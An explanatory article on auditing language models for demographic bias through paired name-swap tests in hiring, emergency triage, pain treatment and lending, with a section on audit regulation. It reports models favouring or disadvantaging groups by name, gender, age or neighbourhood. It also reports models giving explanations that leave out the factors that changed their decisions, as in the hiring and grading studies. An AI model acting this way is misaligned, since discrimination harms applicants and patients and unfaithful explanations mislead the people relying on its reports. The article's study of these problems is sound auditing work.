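The design comes from field experiments on employers. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up CVs to companies in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a gap of 1.6 points. An employer might notice the same CV under two names, so these experiments have to vary the CVs and assign the names at random. Tests of a model don't have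 to do either.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design to 14 models, each of which gave one-word decisions on 24,024 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured White names. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation is a single model.

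### What a name conveys

A name can suggest a person's class, age or region as well as their ethnicity. If distinctively Black names are more common in poorer families, a model that marks down applicants from poor backgrounds will produce a racial gap without responding to race. Applicants with those names lose out either way, but the cause affects how the model will treat a Black applicant whose name is equally common among White people.

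As with wordings, one example per group is too few, because a name can affect decisions for reasons unrelated to the group. Suppose ethnicity has no effect, but individual names raise or lower the approval rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. An audit with one name per group would typically show a gap of about √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points between groups. With 20 names per group, the typical gap falls to 4.2 / √20 ≈ 0.9 points.

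Adding more names cannot remove an association that nearly all the names in a group share. To control for such associations, researchers can ask people to rate each name for class, age and region, then choose Black and White names with similar ratings. Ratings from the model being tested are also useful, because its associations may differ from people's.

Another remedy is to state the group outright, as in "The applicant is a Black woman". This leaves no doubt about the group, but real applications rarely include such a sentence. Developers also train models to be careful about race when a prompt mentions it, so a model might respond more cautiously to the sentence than to a name. For this reason, Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested both kinds of signal. They cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million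 prompts and found that different signals of the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Changing the signal could even reverse the apparent bias.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, the same two researchers, Young and Matthews (2026), had models read descriptions of emergency patients and rate how urgently each needed care. When both the name and the stated gender changed, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tended to rate the female version as less urgent. When only the stated gender changed, DeepSeek still did this, but Gemini rated neither version as consistently more urgent, so an audit limited to that change would have missed Gemini's tendency.

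### Hiring prompts with realistic details

The rest of the prompt also affects the results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from information technology and changed the names and pronouns. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models from Google and Mistral. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and with a short, simple prompt the gaps between groups were close to zero.

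The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women, though generally by smaller margins.

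Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the racial gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected nearly everyone. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. They were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages from Meta's careers page that praise diversity, which might have explained the direction.

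Some of the contrast between simple and realistic prompts may be a ceiling effect. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. If a name multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same amount with both prompts, an 11-point gap at 40% acceptance would shrink to about 5 points at 87%. The measured gap with the simple prompt was only 2 points, so the ceiling probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, an employer that interviews one applicant in ten learns little from an audit in which the model accepts nearly everyone.

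Removing names may not be enough to hide a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks removed demographic details from CVs and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and location. But they also used unrelated scenarios to identify a pattern in the open-weight models' internal numbers that distinguished Black people from White people. Setting this pattern to a neutral midpoint greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

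Later studies support the direction of these results more than their size. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested the same CVs on seven models that reasoned before deciding, and found gaps of 3 to 5 points in favour of Black and female candidates. This is only a partial replication because it reused the CVs. The researchers also found preferences for women and minority applicants in invented loan and university applications, though not in every model.

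Young and Matthews describe a stricter, preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical decisions, in which the applications differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Having the model rank candidates instead of rating them made as much difference as changing the names did.

Age shows a different pattern from race and gender. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They ran each version 20 times, using both candidate orders equally often. They compared each model before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Post-training lowered the callback rate for candidates over 45 by 3.6 points relative to those under 35. The study indicated age by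 graduation year, which is an ambiguous signal because a candidate who graduated 30 years ago with the same work history as a recent graduate may appear to have achieved less in the time.

### Medical and lending decisions

In the largest medical study, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient identities, and collected 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often. Some of these labels may be relevant to care. A doctor may have good reason to treat a homeless patient differently, but it is hard to find a reason to treat a Black patient differently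 when the symptoms are the same.

Young and Matthews found no such differences in pain treatment. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, with patients of four races and both sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction. On cases written by clinicians, nearly all the comparisons of pain ratings showed equivalence to within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise, and the researchers' first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

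In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a less direct signal of race, the applicant's neighbourhood, affects lending decisions. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations and made a second version of each, using the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Llama 3.1 8B rejected the versions from minority neighbourhoods 12.0 percentage points more often on average. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, the gap reached 20.6 points. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

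These gaps disadvantage minorities, unlike those in the hiring studies, but the models were much smaller than leading models. The prompt also gave no credit score and listed the neighbourhood's minority percentage alongside the applicant's income and debts, which may have made the percentage seem relevant. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap to 5.6 points. Telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

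Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons models gave when they refused both versions. Mistral 7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, but its reasons differed. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave the vague reason "other" in 51.3% of these refusals, compared with 7.7% for the White neighbourhoods. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason like "other", so an audit that checked only decisions would miss this disadvantage.

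### Can the model's explanation replace the test?

If models reported what had influenced them, an auditor could simply read their explanations. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six graders, which compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt attached a made-up label to each text, for instance that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the texts alone. For the stories, four of the graders shifted towards the first-named label by these amounts, in percentage points:

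| Labels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku | Explanations that mentioned the label (highest of the four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 71 | 1% |
| Human author or language model | 16 | 7 | 11 | 25 | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | 8 | 19 | 46 | 65 | 5.5% |
| Old or young author | 8 | 7 | 15 | 29 | 0% |
| Male or female author | −2 | 1 | −2 | −6 | 0% |
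| Black or White author | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0% |

The researchers describe these figures as the share of verdicts that changed, but they calculated net differences, so the true share may be higher.

The date and the author's education had large effects that the explanations hardly ever mentioned. Karvonen and Marks found the same omission with race and gender. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's identity changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, describing the candidate's government experience as transferable, but rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, treating that experience as a drawback.

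A model writes each explanation for a single prompt, which doesn't show what the model would have decided if the person had a different name. The experiment provides that comparison. A model's denial that it was influenced, which was common in the direction-flipped audit of moral choices, therefore can't establish whether it was.

But an explanation's failure to mention a detail doesn't prove that the detail had an effect. No explanation mentioned the author's gender, and the shifts for gender were small. With 100 pairs, if a tenth of the verdicts flip by chance, the net shift has a margin of error of about 6 points, so every gender figure in the table could be due to chance. Some of the 63 reversed hiring decisions may also have come from ordinary variation between runs, with no influence to report.

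A model that mentions a detail isn't necessarily swayed by it. On the factual answers, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned loan applicants' demographics only to dismiss them as irrelevant. They therefore report a hidden influence only if the detail significantly shifts decisions and the model cites it as a factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

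### Bias and inconsistency

A decision that changes when the name changes can indicate three different problems. The model may systematically disadvantage one group, be inconsistent with everyone, or be more inconsistent with one group than with another.

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications, of which 50 meet its approval rule. An auditor submits each application several times with a group A name and several times with a group B name. The first model in the table below approves all 50 qualified applications under group A names but always refuses 10 of them under group B names. The second model makes the right decision in 80% of runs, whatever the name. The third is right in 95% of runs with group A names and 80% of runs with group B names.

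| Problem | Approval rate (A / B) | Repeated runs that disagree (A / B) | Qualified applicants refused (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic disadvantage | 50% / 40% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 20% |
| Inconsistency for everyone | 50% / 50% | 32% / 32% | 20% / 20% |
| More inconsistency for group B | 50% / 50% | 10% / 32% | 5% / 20% |

The last two models have no gap in approval rates because wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals cancel out. Yet the third model refuses qualified applicants from group B four times as often as those from group A.

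Ranking the models by how often their decisions differ between the two names is misleading. The decisions differ in 10% of pairs for the first model, 32% for the second and 23% for the third, so the second model looks the worst even though it treats the groups alike. To distinguish unequal treatment from inconsistency between runs, the auditor has to compare approval rates between the groups and measure how often repeated runs disagree within each group.

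The hiring results from Gao and colleagues include both the racial gap and the share of pairs in which the two candidates got different decisions. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of only 0.16 points, but it gave different decisions in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7%. It chose the White name in 1,382 of them and the Black name in 1,421. Gemma 4 31B gave different decisions in just 2.3% of pairs, but it chose the Black name in 354 of them and the White name in 193, for a gap of 0.67 points. Each model ran each application once, so the counts don't separate differences caused by the names from those that would have occurred anyway.

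*EQUITRIAGE*, which compared 9,346 pairs of emergency patients, found an even wider gap between how often ratings changed and how much the changes favored one group. Nemotron 3 Super, a model from Nvidia, changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs when the patient's gender changed, but was only slightly more likely to rate the man as less urgent. DeepSeek V3.1 was far more one-sided, rating the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man.

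The rate at which decisions change when a person's group changes should be compared with how often the same model changes the same kind of decision when given identical input. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a medical AI agent changed its action between identical runs 2.2% of the time when deciding on intensive care, but 17.9% of the time when deciding how cautious to be with controlled drugs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a phrase about the patient's group changed 20.3% of 5,400 clinical answers, with no consistent direction across models. Testing a rewording that leaves the group unchanged would help to interpret that figure, but Yang and colleagues point out that the rewording should change about as many words as the change of group does. Otherwise, a rewording that alters a fifth of the text will make a small change of identity look harmless by comparison.

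### What a change of name leaves out

A paired test holds the rest of the application constant, so it can't detect unfairness that comes from how the model treats those other details. Suppose a lender's model ignores names but refuses anyone with a gap in employment. If more women than men have taken time off to care for children, and those women repay just as reliably, the model will wrongly refuse more women. Changing "Mary" to "Mark" on each application won't change the model's decisions, so the test will miss the problem.

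This has happened on a large scale in health care. A widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted their medical costs instead of their illness. Changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed those costs. To find this kind of error, an auditor needs to know what happened to real people, such as who repaid a loan or needed treatment, and compare the error rates between groups.

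The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. DeepSeek V3.1 tended to rate women as less urgent than otherwise identical men, yet its ratings predicted hospital admission about equally well for both sexes. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a predictor that makes mistakes generally can't have both equally accurate risk scores and equal error rates across the groups. Auditors therefore need to state which kind of fairness they tested.

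Groups can also have unequal outcomes when lenders treat equal applications equally, because applicants' real records differ. In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. Those figures combine any discrimination by lenders with differences in income, debt and credit history, which may reflect past discrimination. A paired test measures only how the model responds to the signal of race.

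Testing one model at a time misses how a modest preference in each can shut some people out of many jobs when employers use similar models. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made the models' choices more alike and raised the share of candidates who were rejected across the models from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among combinations of race, gender and age, the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, mostly because of age.

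### What audit rules require

The best-known audit rule, New York City's Local Law 144, has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias since July 2023, but it doesn't require a paired test. Under the city's rules, auditors calculate the share of candidates the tool selects in each sex and ethnic group, then divide each share by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, though the law doesn't set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

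This calculation normally compares different people with different records, so a low ratio could come from the tool's response to group membership, its response to something else in the applications, or real differences in qualifications. In the invented lending example, the first model would have a ratio of 0.8, but the two inconsistent models would each have a perfect ratio of 1.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. The EU is phasing in requirements for these systems, including assessments before use and monitoring afterwards, but the Act doesn't prescribe a name-swapping test. In the US, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from lenders, issued frameworks in December 2025 and April 2026 that require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. A federal rule, Regulation B, also requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit,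 and an unexplained "other" may not be specific enough.

Courts may give companies more reason to test. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older people. Paired tests could help show whether such software responds to a person's group, but a claim about unequal outcomes would also need data on real applicants.
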